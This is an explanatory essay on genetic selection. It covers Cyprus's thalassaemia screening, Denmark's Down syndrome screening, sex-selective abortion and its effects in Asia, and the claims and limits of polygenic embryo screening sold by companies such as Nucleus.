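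Most such laws elsewhere also require the test but let the couple decide whether to marry. *Statutory Premarital Haemoglobinopathy Screening, Marriage Decisions, and Affected Births* describes two ways affected births can then fall: carriers may decide not to marry each other, or they may marry and use prenatal diagnosis. In Cyprus most carrier couples married anyway, and prenatal diagnosis accounted for most of the fall in affected births.

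### Fewer patients, almost as many carriers

If one person in seven is a carrier, both partners are carriers in one couple in 49, and a quarter of those couples' children are affected. Without screening, that would be one birth in 196, or about 51 in every 10,000. The patients' association estimates that there would be 50 to 75 affected births a year without screening. In 2025 the health minister said that the programme had cut affected births by more than 80%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus leads in thalassaemia fight says health minister* (2025).

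The patient register suggests a larger fall. Angastiniotis and colleagues counted 657 living patients with beta-thalassaemia, of whom only 72 were under 18. That is about four births a year, more than 90% below the expected number. The estimate is rough because some of those children may have been born abroad, and the register leaves out any who died or emigrated. In the north, affected births fell from 18–20 a year before the programme to five in total from 1991 to 2001.

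Some of the remaining births are to couples who knowingly have an affected child because treatment has improved so much. *Global Globin Network Consensus Paper*, which compares 32 countries, describes a steady rate of "voluntary thalassaemia births" in places such as Cyprus.

The faulty gene itself has hardly become rarer. Suppose that every couple of two carriers ends affected pregnancies and tries again until they have as many children as they wanted. Two-thirds of their children will then be carriers. Couples with one carrier still have half their children as carriers. If *c* is the share of carriers among adults and people pair off at random, the share in the next generation is

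*c*(1 − *c*) + (2/3)*c*² = *c* − *c*²/3.

Starting from one in seven, or 14.3%, this gives a carrier share of 13.6%. Without screening, if all the affected children had died young, the share would have fallen slightly faster, to 13.3%. Cyprus found the carriers, as Punnett had wanted eugenists to do, and helped them to have healthy children. This nearly ended the disease among newborns while barely reducing the frequency of the variant. If eugenics means improving the gene pool, the programme hardly counts as eugenics, though it prevented far more cases than any sterilisation law could have.

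### Denmark and Down syndrome

Down syndrome usually arises from an extra copy of chromosome 21 that neither parent carries, so a couple cannot learn their risk by being tested before marriage, and screening has to be done during pregnancy. Since 2004, Denmark has offered every pregnant woman a free test at 11 to 14 weeks. *1. trimester-screeningen og FØTOdatabasen* (Gadsbøll, Sundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A sonographer measures the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck, and a laboratory measures two proteins in the woman's blood. Software combines these with her age to estimate the chance of Down syndrome. If it is 1 in 300 or higher, which happens in up to 5% of pregnancies, she can have a further blood test, or have a sample taken from the placenta or the amniotic fluid for a firm diagnosis. More than 90% of women accept the first test, and it identifies more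 than 90% of affected pregnancies. Most women who receive a diagnosis have an abortion.

Births of children with Down syndrome in Denmark fell almost at once, from more than 50 a year between 2000 and 2004 to 31 in 2005, according to *Down’s syndrome births at an all-time low in Denmark*, a report by Right To Life UK, which campaigns against abortion. Copenhagen Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born* (2020) also reports that the number had halved by 2005, and that it reached 18 in 2019, the lowest since the national registry began in 1970. That is about one birth in 3,400, compared with one in 700 in the United States.

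The 2019 record should not be taken as a new level. Catholic News Agency (2020) carried a comment that it was probably a random fluctuation in an already small number. Early counts also tend to rise as doctors diagnose more of the children. DKNyt's *Kun 20 nyfødte med Downs syndrom i 2011* reported 20 births for 2011 and noted that the 2010 count had since risen by four, to 25, for this reason. *National screening guidelines and developments* (2018) gives a figure of 23 to 35 births a year after the initial fall and reports that most of these children were diagnosed only after birth. Few of their parents had therefore knowingly decided to have a child with Down syndrome, unlike the couples behind Cyprus's voluntary births.

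Danish officials have changed the stated purpose of prenatal testing, as the Danish Council of Ethics, an official advisory body, describes in *Det fosterdiagnostiske program i Danmark*. In 1977 a government committee recommended expanding the tests to prevent the birth of children with severe lifelong handicaps, and it calculated the savings. Testing 3,521 women aged 35 and over would cost 9.5 million kroner and prevent 21 births of children with Down syndrome, whose care would have cost just over 13 million. Testing women under 30 would have cost 124 million more than it saved, which is why testing was offered from age 35. In 1994 the health authority changed the aim to giving women a sound basis for their own decision. The 2003 report that led to the present system went further and proposed that a doctor first find out whether a woman wanted to hear about testing at all.

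Births of children with Down syndrome therefore fell most steeply after officials stopped trying to prevent them. Under Wilkinson and Garrard's definition, the 1977 plan would probably count as eugenics and the 2004 programme would not, although the later programme prevented more births.

### Son preference and ultrasound

In much of China, India and Korea, families traditionally passed property and the family name to sons, who also cared for their parents in old age and performed the rites after their deaths. A daughter joined her husband's family, and in India her parents often had to pay a dowry. Couples who wanted a son used to keep having children until they got one. The chance of having no son is about 1% with six children, 24% with two and 49% with one. As families became smaller, whether by choice or under China's one-child policy, many more couples risked having only daughters.

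An ultrasound scan in the middle months of pregnancy usually shows the sex of the fetus, so a couple could abort a girl and try again. According to *Missing Girls in India*, ultrasound machines reached some Indian centres in the late 1970s and spread in the 1980s, and reports of aborted female fetuses soon followed. Before that, the shortage of girls came mainly from neglect or infanticide after birth. The economist Amartya Sen described the change as a move from inequality in mortality to inequality in natality, though other researchers think some parents discriminated against girls both before and after birth. A blood test now reveals the sex by about the tenth week, and clinics that test embryos can identify it before pregnancy.

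Son preference has also persisted among migrants to rich countries with no limit on family size. *Sex ratios at birth in Australia according to mother's country of birth* covers all 5.6 million births reported there between 1997 and 2016. Women born in China and India had more boys than expected, especially if they had already had two children.

### The ratios and the missing births

The sex ratio at birth is the number of boys born for every 100 girls. *The Sex Ratio at Birth for 5,338,853 Deliveries in China* gives 103 to 107 as the normal range in large populations. China's censuses recorded 108.9 in 1982, 116.9 in 2000 and 117.9 in 2010, and the government's statistics bureau reported a peak of 121.2 in 2004.

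| Country | Boys per 100 girls at the peak | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| China | 121 (2004) | 111 (2020) |
| South Korea | 116.5 (1990) | 105 (2023) |
| India | about 114 (2003–05) | about 110 (2019–21) |

The Korean figures come from the national statistics office, China's later figure from its 2020 census, and the Indian figures from a government survey that continuously samples births. India's separate family health survey gives a lower figure, about 108 for 2019–21.

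Chao, Gerland and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic assessment of the sex ratio at birth for all countries and estimation of national imbalances and regional reference levels*, estimated how many girls were missing because of sex selection. Using records and surveys from 202 countries, they first estimated each region's natural sex ratio at birth, leaving out data that selection might have distorted. These ratios ranged from about 103 boys per 100 girls in sub-Saharan Africa to about 106 in eastern Asia. They then fitted a statistical model to the 29 countries where they thought selection was a risk, allowing the ratio to rise above its natural level, stay there and fall back. They found strong evidence of a rise in 12 countries.

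The number of missing births is the number of girls expected minus the number actually born. The expected number is the number of boys divided by the natural ratio of boys to girls. If 118 boys are born for every 100 girls and the natural ratio is 106.3 to 100, 111 girls would be expected, so 11 are missing. The estimated total for 1970 to 2017 was 23.1 million, with an uncertainty range of 19.0 to 28.3 million. China accounted for 11.9 million and India for 10.6 million. Because the method measures a gap in the records rather than abortions, it can also count girls whose parents hid them from officials and registered them late. This was a problem in China, where parents could be fined heavily for a second child.

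A small share of parents can cause a large imbalance. In the example above, the 11 missing girls are about 5% of the 229 children who would have been born. Most Chinese couples never aborted a girl, even when the sex ratio was near its peak.

### Unmarried men, trafficked women and crime

China's 2020 census found about 17.5 million more men than women aged 20 to 40. The shortage of brides mainly affects poor rural men, because women can marry into richer families and places. The shortage also grows over time, since men who fail to marry one year compete with younger men the next. In *Skewed Sex Ratios at Birth and Future Marriage Squeeze in China and India* (2012), the demographer Christophe Guilmoto projected that even if sex ratios at birth soon returned to normal, men looking to marry would outnumber women by more than 50% for three decades.

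Some families buy a wife from traffickers. For *Give Us a Baby and We'll Let You Go* (2019), Human Rights Watch interviewed 37 women and girls from northern Myanmar who had been sold into China, often after traffickers promised them a job. Families locked them in rooms and raped them so that they would become pregnant. A study by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and a Kachin women's organisation estimated that about 7,500 women from the same region were forced into marriage in one part of China between 2013 and 2017. Poverty and civil war made these women easy to deceive, but demand for them came largely from the shortage of brides.

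In *Sex Ratios and Crime*, Edlund, Li and colleagues (2013) compared Chinese provinces over time. Where the ratio of men to women aged 16 to 25 rose by 1%, violent and property crime rose by 3.4%, and they attributed about a seventh of China's rise in crime to the imbalance. Other differences between provinces could explain some of the increase, and the comparison does not show that unmarried men committed the additional crimes.

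### How South Korea's ratio returned to normal

In 1987, South Korea banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus, but the ratio of boys to girls at birth kept rising for three more years. In the early 1990s there were about twice as many boys as girls among third and later children. The government increased the penalties in 1994, and the ratio then fell, reaching the normal range by 2007.

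*The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (Chung and Das Gupta, 2007) uses surveys to explain why the preference weakened. The share of married women who said they must have a son fell from nearly half in 1985 to about a sixth in 2003. Rising education and urbanisation explained only about a quarter of this fall. The rest came from changing attitudes among all groups of women, including rural women and those with little schooling. Daughters could now earn money and help their parents, many old people had pensions or savings, and courts and parliament were dismantling the family law that had made a man the legal head of each household.

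Enforcement may have helped, but the ban had failed while most families wanted sons, so it cannot explain why they stopped wanting them. In 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down what was left of the ban on disclosing fetal sex, reasoning that son preference had faded and the rule no longer served its purpose. China and India have similar bans and still have skewed sex ratios.

### Why the verdicts differ

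Few people would consider a thalassaemia clinic morally equivalent to a clinic that aborts girls, but the non-identity argument treats the two kinds of selection alike. The choice did not harm a healthy Cypriot whose mother ended an affected pregnancy the year before, or a Chinese boy whose mother aborted a girl. In both countries, most parents got the kind of child they wanted.

Most people would say that thalassaemia is a disease and being female is not. Thalassaemia makes a life harder however other people behave, which gives an impersonal reason to have a child without it. The reason is limited, because patients in Cyprus now have lives well worth living. Nine in ten survive to 40, and more than half of the adults have married or live with a partner. A girl's sex makes her life harder only where other people treat her badly. But if parents simply ought to choose the child likely to have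 the better life, they would have a reason to choose sons wherever women are oppressed. Appealing to disease avoids this result only if we add that society should remove disadvantages created by prejudice rather than select against the people who would suffer them. This principle separates thalassaemia from sex quite well, but it fits Down syndrome less neatly, because people disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the condition and how much from poor schooling, isolation and low expectations.

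The effects on other people also differ. In Cyprus, having fewer new patients left more blood and money for those already ill, which is partly why their parents campaigned for screening. The shortage of girls in China left men unmarried and led to a market in trafficked women. A woman trafficked from Myanmar would almost certainly have been born whatever couples in rural China did, so the non-identity argument does not rule out her complaint. Her complaint is mainly against those who sold and bought her, but the shortage helped make selling her profitable.

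The unmarried man's complaint is less clear. This is a collective-action problem, since no single couple's choice made a noticeable difference to him, and he might not have been born if nobody had selected sons. The harms of a skewed sex ratio also don't explain every objection to sex selection. If couples aborted as many boys as girls, the ratio would be normal and these harms would disappear, but many people would still object to aborting a fetus because of its sex.

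Pressure on the pregnant woman explains part of what remains. Puri, Adams and colleagues (2011) interviewed 65 Indian immigrant women in the United States who had sought sex selection. Many described verbal or physical abuse by husbands or mothers-in-law for failing to have sons. A woman who aborts a daughter to escape a beating has not got what she wanted, and she already existed when her family mistreated her. Screening for disease can also involve pressure. In Cyprus, a couple with a wedding booked will find it hard to refuse the church certificate, and Gadsbøll and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether routine screening puts implicit pressure on Danish women to have an abortion. These pressures are much weaker, and a woman in either country can decline the prenatal test without being beaten. But the high uptake does not show how freely women chose, since nearly all of them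 might accept the test either because they want it or because everyone else does.

### The expressivist objection

Some disabled people and their supporters object to selection against disability because of what it communicates to people who already live with the condition. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection. Parens and Asch (1999) set it out in *The Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* on behalf of a group of scholars who disagreed about its strength. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, distinguished between a woman who does not want any child at the moment and a woman who wants a child but rejects this one after learning a single fact about it. She thought the second decision lets one trait stand for the whole person, much as prejudice does. In Iceland, nearly all women with a confirmed diagnosis of Down syndrome end the pregnancy, and only two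 or three children with the condition are born each year. People with Down syndrome and their families there make a similar complaint, that systematically searching for such fetuses undermines their dignity, according to *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries* (2026), an article from UNRIC, the United Nations' regional information centre.

The main reply is that one can think a condition worth avoiding without thinking less of the people who have it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan developed this argument in *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996). Pregnant women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and nobody thinks this insults people who have spina bifida. Another reply is that an abortion does not in itself express a view of disabled people. A woman may end a pregnancy because she is exhausted, poor or already caring for another ill child, so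 others cannot infer her view of disabled people from the abortion alone.

Asch's supporters can answer that folic acid protects a child who will be born either way, whereas selection changes which child is born. The example shows that wanting to avoid a condition is innocent, but not that every means of avoiding it is acceptable. Even so, the reply to Asch seems right about most individual women, who have their own reasons.

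It is less convincing about governments, which choose the conditions to look for and publish their reasons. When the Danish committee of 1977 compared the cost of 21 children with Down syndrome with the cost of testing, the message to people with Down syndrome was clear. Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Iceland, makes the same distinction. She thinks that society should support parents' choices as private ones, but that which tests to offer is a political question, on which people with the condition and their families should have a central voice. In Cyprus they had that voice. The parents who pressed for screening also won free treatment for every patient in 1978, which made it hard to see the programme as a wish to get rid of people who already had the disease.

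The objection is stronger against sex selection, because Buchanan's reply depends on separating the condition from the person. A couple can say that they would love a child with thalassaemia and still want to spare a child the transfusions. But when a couple abort a girl because they want a boy, there is no illness to avoid, and their reason is that they or their relatives value daughters less than sons.

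## Polygenic embryo screening in fertility clinics

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilises the eggs outside the body, can choose among embryos before pregnancy begins, whereas parents in Cyprus and Denmark test a pregnancy and then decide whether to end it. Clinics have checked IVF embryos for single-gene diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, since the early 1990s, and later began checking for missing or extra chromosomes. Several American companies now also sell polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict a trait or disease risk. These scores can rank embryos that all pass the older tests. In 2021 the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

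### From egg retrieval to transfer

The woman takes hormone injections for about ten days so that many eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them through a needle. The laboratory fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five or six days. An embryologist then removes several cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would become the placenta, and freezes the embryo while the laboratory tests the cells.

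A few cells hold too little DNA to read directly, so the laboratory first copies it many times. The laboratory then reads several hundred thousand places in the genome where people commonly differ, and uses the parents' DNA to correct errors and fill gaps. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, used this method on embryos from a hospital in Changsha, China. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that the cells of an early embryo are not always genetically identical, so the sample may not match the inner cells that become the child. This mismatch matters more for chromosome tests than for polygenic scores, because nearly all the variants in a score are inherited from the parents and are therefore present in every cell.

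To calculate the score, a computer counts how many copies of each variant the embryo carries (none, one or two), multiplies each count by that variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many thousands of adults with their traits. Wang and colleagues used 263 variants for breast cancer, while the intelligence score sold by the company Nucleus Genomics uses about seven million, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

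Clinics usually rule out embryos with a serious single-gene disorder or the wrong number of chromosomes, then transfer the one that looks healthiest under the microscope to the woman's uterus. With polygenic scores, the couple rank the remaining embryos by predicted disease risk or a predicted trait such as height. The doctor thaws and transfers the top-ranked embryo first. If it fails to implant or the pregnancy miscarries, the couple try the next one.

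### Why scores predict less well between siblings

Strangers differ genetically because they have different parents and because each person inherits a random half of each parent's genes. One couple's embryos differ only through that random inheritance, which accounts for half the genetic variation in a population if people pair off at random. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) models each embryo's score as the average of its parents' scores plus a random deviation, whose variance is half that of scores in the whole population. Even a perfect score would therefore have only half as much variance among a couple's embryos as in the population. The geneticist Alexander Gusev makes the same point in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on his blog, The Infinitesimal. He thinks the loss of accuracy is substantial but still leaves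 room for selection to have an effect.

Scores for some traits lose more than this, because association studies compare strangers and pick up influences other than a person's own genes. If a variant is more common in a prosperous region with good schools, researchers may link it to high test results even if it has no effect on the brain. Parents who carry a certain variant might also read more to their children, and the variant would then seem to make the children better readers. Brothers and sisters usually grow up in the same region and home, so neither influence explains why one does better than another. These distortions are largest for cognitive and educational traits.

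Within-family accuracy is therefore the figure that matters to a couple choosing among embryos. Researchers measure it by testing how well a score predicts differences between siblings. Klausner and colleagues report that Genomic Prediction instead based its online risk calculator on unrelated people, which exaggerates the benefit.

Accuracy also falls when a couple's ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies, most of whom were of European descent. Couples from West Africa or South India, for example, will usually get a less reliable ranking of their embryos for the same price.

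### The expected gain from choosing the best embryo

For a trait that varies continuously, such as height or IQ, a short formula gives the expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score instead of an average one:

gain in standard deviations = E(*n*) × √(*R*²/2).

*R*² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains, estimated within families. The formula halves it because only half of that variance lies between siblings, then takes the square root to convert variance into standard deviations. E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, so it measures how far above average the best of *n* embryos is likely to score. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

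At the *R*² of 0.19 that Nucleus gives for intelligence, √(0.19/2) is 0.308. With five embryos, the gain is 1.16 × 0.308 = 0.36 SD, or 5.4 IQ points at 15 points per SD. With ten, it is 0.47 SD, or 7.1 points. The table also shows the gain for an older, weaker score with an *R*² of 0.04.

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain at *R*² = 0.04 | Gain at *R*² = 0.19 | Gap between best and worst at *R*² = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
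| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 points | 3.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |

The gain grows more slowly as the number of embryos rises. Going from five to ten adds 1.7 points, and going from ten to twenty would add only another 1.5. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance the score explains, so a score must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

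The formula assumes that the couple choose an embryo by this score alone. If they give equal weight to two unrelated and equally accurate scores, such as one for intelligence and one for height, the gain on each falls by about 30%. The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, which happens much less often than company brochures imply.

### Nucleus's 14 points

Nucleus Genomics, founded in 2021 by Kian Sadeghi, has raised about $32 million from investors including Founders Fund, billionaire Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. On 18 September 2026 Sadeghi announced a new set of models called Vitruvian. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), he wrote that Vitruvian's intelligence model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

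Nucleus's technical paper shows where the number comes from. The company expects a gap between the highest and lowest scores of 14.3 points in a batch of ten embryos and 10.8 in a batch of five. The formula gives nearly the same figures, so the arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is misleading. Without the test, a doctor would choose by the embryos' appearance, which is almost unrelated to intelligence, so a couple would on average get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the lowest score is expected to fall as far below the average as the highest rises above it, so the gap is twice the gain. The technical paper's own estimates of the gain over an average embryo are about seven points with ten embryos and about five with five.

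Even the halved figures are about twice an earlier independent estimate. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in the journal *Cell* that screening would gain about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and about 3 with ten. Those gains correspond to an *R*² of about 0.04 in the formula, so Nucleus claims its score explains nearly five times as much variance.

Part of the improvement is plausible, because researchers have collected far more data since 2019. Nucleus reports that it built the score from association data on about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Another part comes from a statistical correction. The siblings had taken only a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which measures ability imprecisely, so Nucleus estimated that its score would explain 19% of the variance if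 the test were perfectly reliable. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, the score would explain about 11% of the variance in the siblings' actual results, and choosing among five embryos would gain about 4 points on that test instead of 5.4. The correction is reasonable because parents care about their child's ability, not the result of one short test, but the corrected figure depends on how reliable Nucleus assumes the test to be.

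Any polygenic score is also limited by how much of the variance in intelligence scores common variants explain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an essay by Gwern Branwen using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that they explain at least 33%. On that basis, using the best possible score to choose among ten embryos would gain about 9 points. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the variance due to common variants, which implies that common variants explain about 31% in total, close to the older estimate. Gusev argues that the limit should be estimated from studies within families. He reports that these agree closely with studies of unrelated people for most traits, but not for behavioural, cognitive and socioeconomic ones. If common variants explain less of the difference in intelligence between siblings than between unrelated people, the true limit is lower than 9 points and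 Nucleus's 19% figure is harder to believe.

Herasight, a competitor, has published stronger evidence that scores for intelligence work within families. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests a new score in two separate groups of siblings and concludes that a person's own genes account for most of its predictive power. A score that passes such a test reflects more than differences in upbringing. An *Editor's Note* published with the paper disclosed that one of the journal's associate editors was a consultant for Herasight and stated that he had no part in the decision to publish. The main support for both companies' scores comes from people with a commercial interest in them, and neither company needed an outside team to replicate its results before it began selling the scores.

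### The advertising ruling

In the autumn of 2025 Nucleus put posters in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby" and the claim that "IQ is 50% genetic". The 50% figure is a reasonable summary of studies of adults, but it covers all genetic influences on intelligence in a whole population. The company's score captures less than half of that influence, and only half of what it captures differs between siblings.

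The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, ruled on Nucleus's claims about a week before the Vitruvian announcement in September 2026. It recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest, because the company had not shown that it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ in a group. Nucleus said it would appeal and complained that the division's "conclusions cannot be reconciled". Freedom Bunker, in an article dated early November, found no ruling on the appeal. The NAD's recommendations are not legally binding, but it can refer companies that ignore them to federal regulators.

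The watchdog's objection holds even if the 19% is correct. A score that explains 19% of the variance between siblings has a correlation of 0.44 with their actual differences. If two embryos both became children, the one with the higher score would be the more intelligent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ten embryos, the top-ranked one would often not become the most intelligent child. A couple could therefore gain several points on average and still have little reason to believe they had picked the best embryo for intelligence.

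Other critics object more generally to using scores this way. An article in Live Science (2026) accepts that polygenic scores are valuable for research but calls them "typically unreliable guides" to one person's future. Nucleus had promised in a 2025 press release that an embryo's DNA file could tell parents more about their baby's future than any other test available at that stage. In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery dismissed the company's earlier product as tone-deaf marketing. Both the company's average and the critics' doubts are defensible, because an average gain of 5 points is real but small compared with the typical difference of about 12 points between siblings.

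### How the threshold model works for diseases

A person either develops type 1 diabetes or does not, so the formula for IQ points doesn't apply directly. Geneticists instead use the model behind the estimate for schizophrenia in Germany. It assumes that liability to a disease, which combines genetic and environmental influences, follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a threshold develops the disease. The threshold depends on how common the disease is. Klausner and colleagues assume that 0.87% of people develop schizophrenia, which puts the threshold 2.38 SD above the average.

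Choosing the embryo with the lowest score lowers the expected liability. The best schizophrenia score in the example explains about 7% of the variance in liability, so siblings' scores have a standard deviation of √(0.07/2), or 0.19. The lowest of five embryos is expected to score 1.16 × 0.19 = 0.22 SD below the family average. This small shift moves an average embryo from 2.38 to 2.60 SD below the threshold, which roughly halves the risk because a bell curve thins out quickly at its edges.

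This result sounds larger as a relative reduction (about half) than as an absolute one (about 0.4 percentage points, from 0.87% to between 0.4% and 0.5%). More than 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main US professional body for fertility doctors, gives a similar example in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). Screening is predicted to lower the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35% for children of European ancestry. Since only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, this is a fall of 0.12 percentage points, or about one case prevented for every 800 couples.

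Companies tend to advertise the relative risk reduction. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) is a review of 54 articles, several of which criticize this practice. Many also express doubt that patients, or even their doctors, understand the difference between relative and absolute risk reduction. Leaflets would be more honest if they gave both figures, and the absolute one is more useful for deciding whether to pay for the test.

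The benefit is larger for couples who start with a higher risk. Klausner and colleagues consider parents who are both healthy but already have a child with type 1 diabetes, and whose own scores for the disease are high. They estimate that screening five embryos lowers the next child's risk from 4.45% to 2.24%, preventing about one case per 45 such couples. If one parent has schizophrenia and the couple can expect about four embryos, screening lowers the child's risk of schizophrenia from 7.95% to 6.43%. The relative reduction is only about a fifth, but the absolute reduction is larger than for a couple with no family history.

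Couples can also exclude only the highest-risk embryos instead of choosing the lowest-risk one. This leaves more embryos to try but reduces risk less. In another example, a couple with two embryos that could each lead to a birth excludes any in the top tenth of scores for heart disease. The child's risk falls only from 8.3% to 7.91%, because most embryos chosen at random would not have been in the top tenth anyway.

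All of these figures are model predictions. Schizophrenia and type 2 diabetes usually appear in adolescence or later, and the oldest children selected by polygenic score are still young. The model also assumes that liability follows a bell curve, which is less accurate for diseases such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, where a few variants have large effects.

### Failed transfers

Many embryo transfers fail, even when the embryo has the right number of chromosomes. Earlier models, including those behind the companies' calculators, assumed that the chosen embryo would be born. Klausner and colleagues assume in their examples that half of transfers fail. If the top-ranked embryo fails, the couple move on to the second, which has a worse score. Their child therefore comes from the highest-ranked embryo that can result in a birth, and nobody can tell in advance which embryos can.

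Klausner and colleagues prove that estimates of the benefit are still too high when they use the average number of possible births instead of the number of embryos. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, so having fewer possible births than average reduces the benefit more than having more than average increases it. The overstatement is substantial for couples who can expect up to about four or five births from one round of egg retrieval, which includes most couples.

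Correcting for failed transfers can make a large difference. For a couple with five embryos and no family history of schizophrenia, the same model gives a relative risk reduction of about 50% if every transfer works and about 30% if half of them fail. Failed transfers also reduce the expected gain in IQ. If half of all transfers fail and the couple keep trying until they have a child, the expected gain at an *R*² of 0.19 drops from 5.4 to about 3.0 points with five embryos, and from 7.1 to about 5.2 with ten.

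### Breast-cancer scores in real embryos

Most estimates of the benefit come from simulated couples, but Wang and colleagues used real embryos. They chose breast cancer because its polygenic scores are among the best tested, and first checked how well three of these scores worked within families. They compared 74 women who had developed breast cancer with 110 of their sisters who had not. All the unaffected sisters were older than the patients had been at diagnosis, which makes it less likely that they would develop the disease later.

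The best score had an AUROC of 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen breast cancer patient would score higher than a randomly chosen unaffected woman 60% of the time. The uncertainty range was 0.52 to 0.68, so the score might be only slightly better than chance. Women in the top tenth of scores had about four times the odds of breast cancer as the other women, but with so few patients the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.6.

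Wang and colleagues then scored 1,722 embryos from 310 rounds of IVF. The couples had sought testing for an inherited single-gene disorder, and no doctor used the polygenic scores to choose an embryo. The researchers later compared the embryo that ranked first by appearance with the one that ranked first by breast-cancer score. After they excluded embryos with the harmful gene, the embryo chosen by score was on average 12 percentile points lower on the risk scale. The difference shrank to 10 points when they also excluded embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes, which left fewer to choose from. Moving someone from the 55th to the 45th percentile of a score this weak changes her risk of cancer very little, and Wang and colleagues state that they did not show a reduction in disease.

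The parents' scores limited the choice further. When both parents were in the top fifth for risk, 71% of their embryos were too. When at least one parent was in the bottom fifth, only 7% of the embryos were in the top fifth. Couples at the highest genetic risk therefore had few low-risk embryos to choose from. In families with a harmful mutation in the *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* gene, the mutation mattered much more than the polygenic score, and the standard single-gene test already detects it.

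These couples were also unusually good candidates for selection. They had an average of 3.1 embryos suitable for transfer, and 55% had at least three. Among patients who came to the same hospital for chromosome testing, many of whom are older women, the average was 1.7, and 28% had at least three. Many IVF patients will have one or two usable embryos, and a couple with only one gains nothing from ranking. The examples with ten embryos apply to a few young and fertile patients, including some who don't need IVF to have a child.

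### The professional verdict

In an opinion published in December 2025, ASRM described screening for polygenic disease as a "nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not offer as a service and doctors should use only in research supervised by an ethics board. The society declined to discuss selection for traits such as height and intelligence because it considers them outside the scope of reproductive medicine. European and American genetics societies had reached similar conclusions about disease screening.

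The opinion gives several reasons for caution. Many patients have too few embryos for a ranking to matter. The effects in today's scores were estimated from older adults, whose diets and surroundings may be very different from those of a child born now. A variant can also influence more than one trait, so choosing for one may worsen another. Ishii cites 2022 research that linked higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. Herasight's researchers say their score for cognitive ability is mostly associated with better health, so such trade-offs may not be a serious problem for intelligence. But couples cannot check every disease that a choice might affect.

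Supporters of screening reply that doctors already have evidence that it works. Cohn and colleagues quote employees and shareholders of one company who cite predicted risk reductions of more than 50% for several diseases. Some of this evidence comes from comparing pairs of adult siblings to see whether the one with the lower risk score had less disease. This is a sensible substitute for a trial, since siblings are in effect embryos from the same couple that were all born.

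ASRM and other critics want prospective studies that follow the selected children into adulthood. For diseases of late middle age, the results would take 50 years or more. Such proof can't be obtained before the technology is either in use or abandoned, so demanding it amounts to a long ban. Parents who already have embryos and must choose one could reasonably act on the weaker evidence from siblings. The case for screening is much weaker for a fertile woman who would undergo IVF only to have her embryos scored, because she takes on the risks of hormone treatment and egg retrieval for a small and uncertain benefit to a future child. ASRM has ethical concerns about IVF done solely for this purpose.

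### Companies, prices and the law

The companies that come up most often are Genomic Prediction, Nucleus, Orchid and Herasight. Genomic Prediction began with scores for diseases, from diabetes to schizophrenia, and partnered with Nucleus in June 2025, according to a press release (Nucleus Genomics, 2025). Orchid also offers disease scores and lets couples enter some of their family history in an online calculator. Herasight published scores for 17 diseases, tested within families, in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*. Its marketing has drawn criticism, including in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026), a *New Atlantis* article on how companies like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

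Nucleus has the longest list of traits. MeteoWeb counts 35 prediction models in the company's Vitruvian set, covering diseases such as breast cancer and schizophrenia as well as height, body mass index, baldness and eye colour. Nucleus also tells customers that it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Offering both services makes commercial sense, but customers may not see that a polygenic score cannot give the fairly definite answer that a test for a single-gene disease can.

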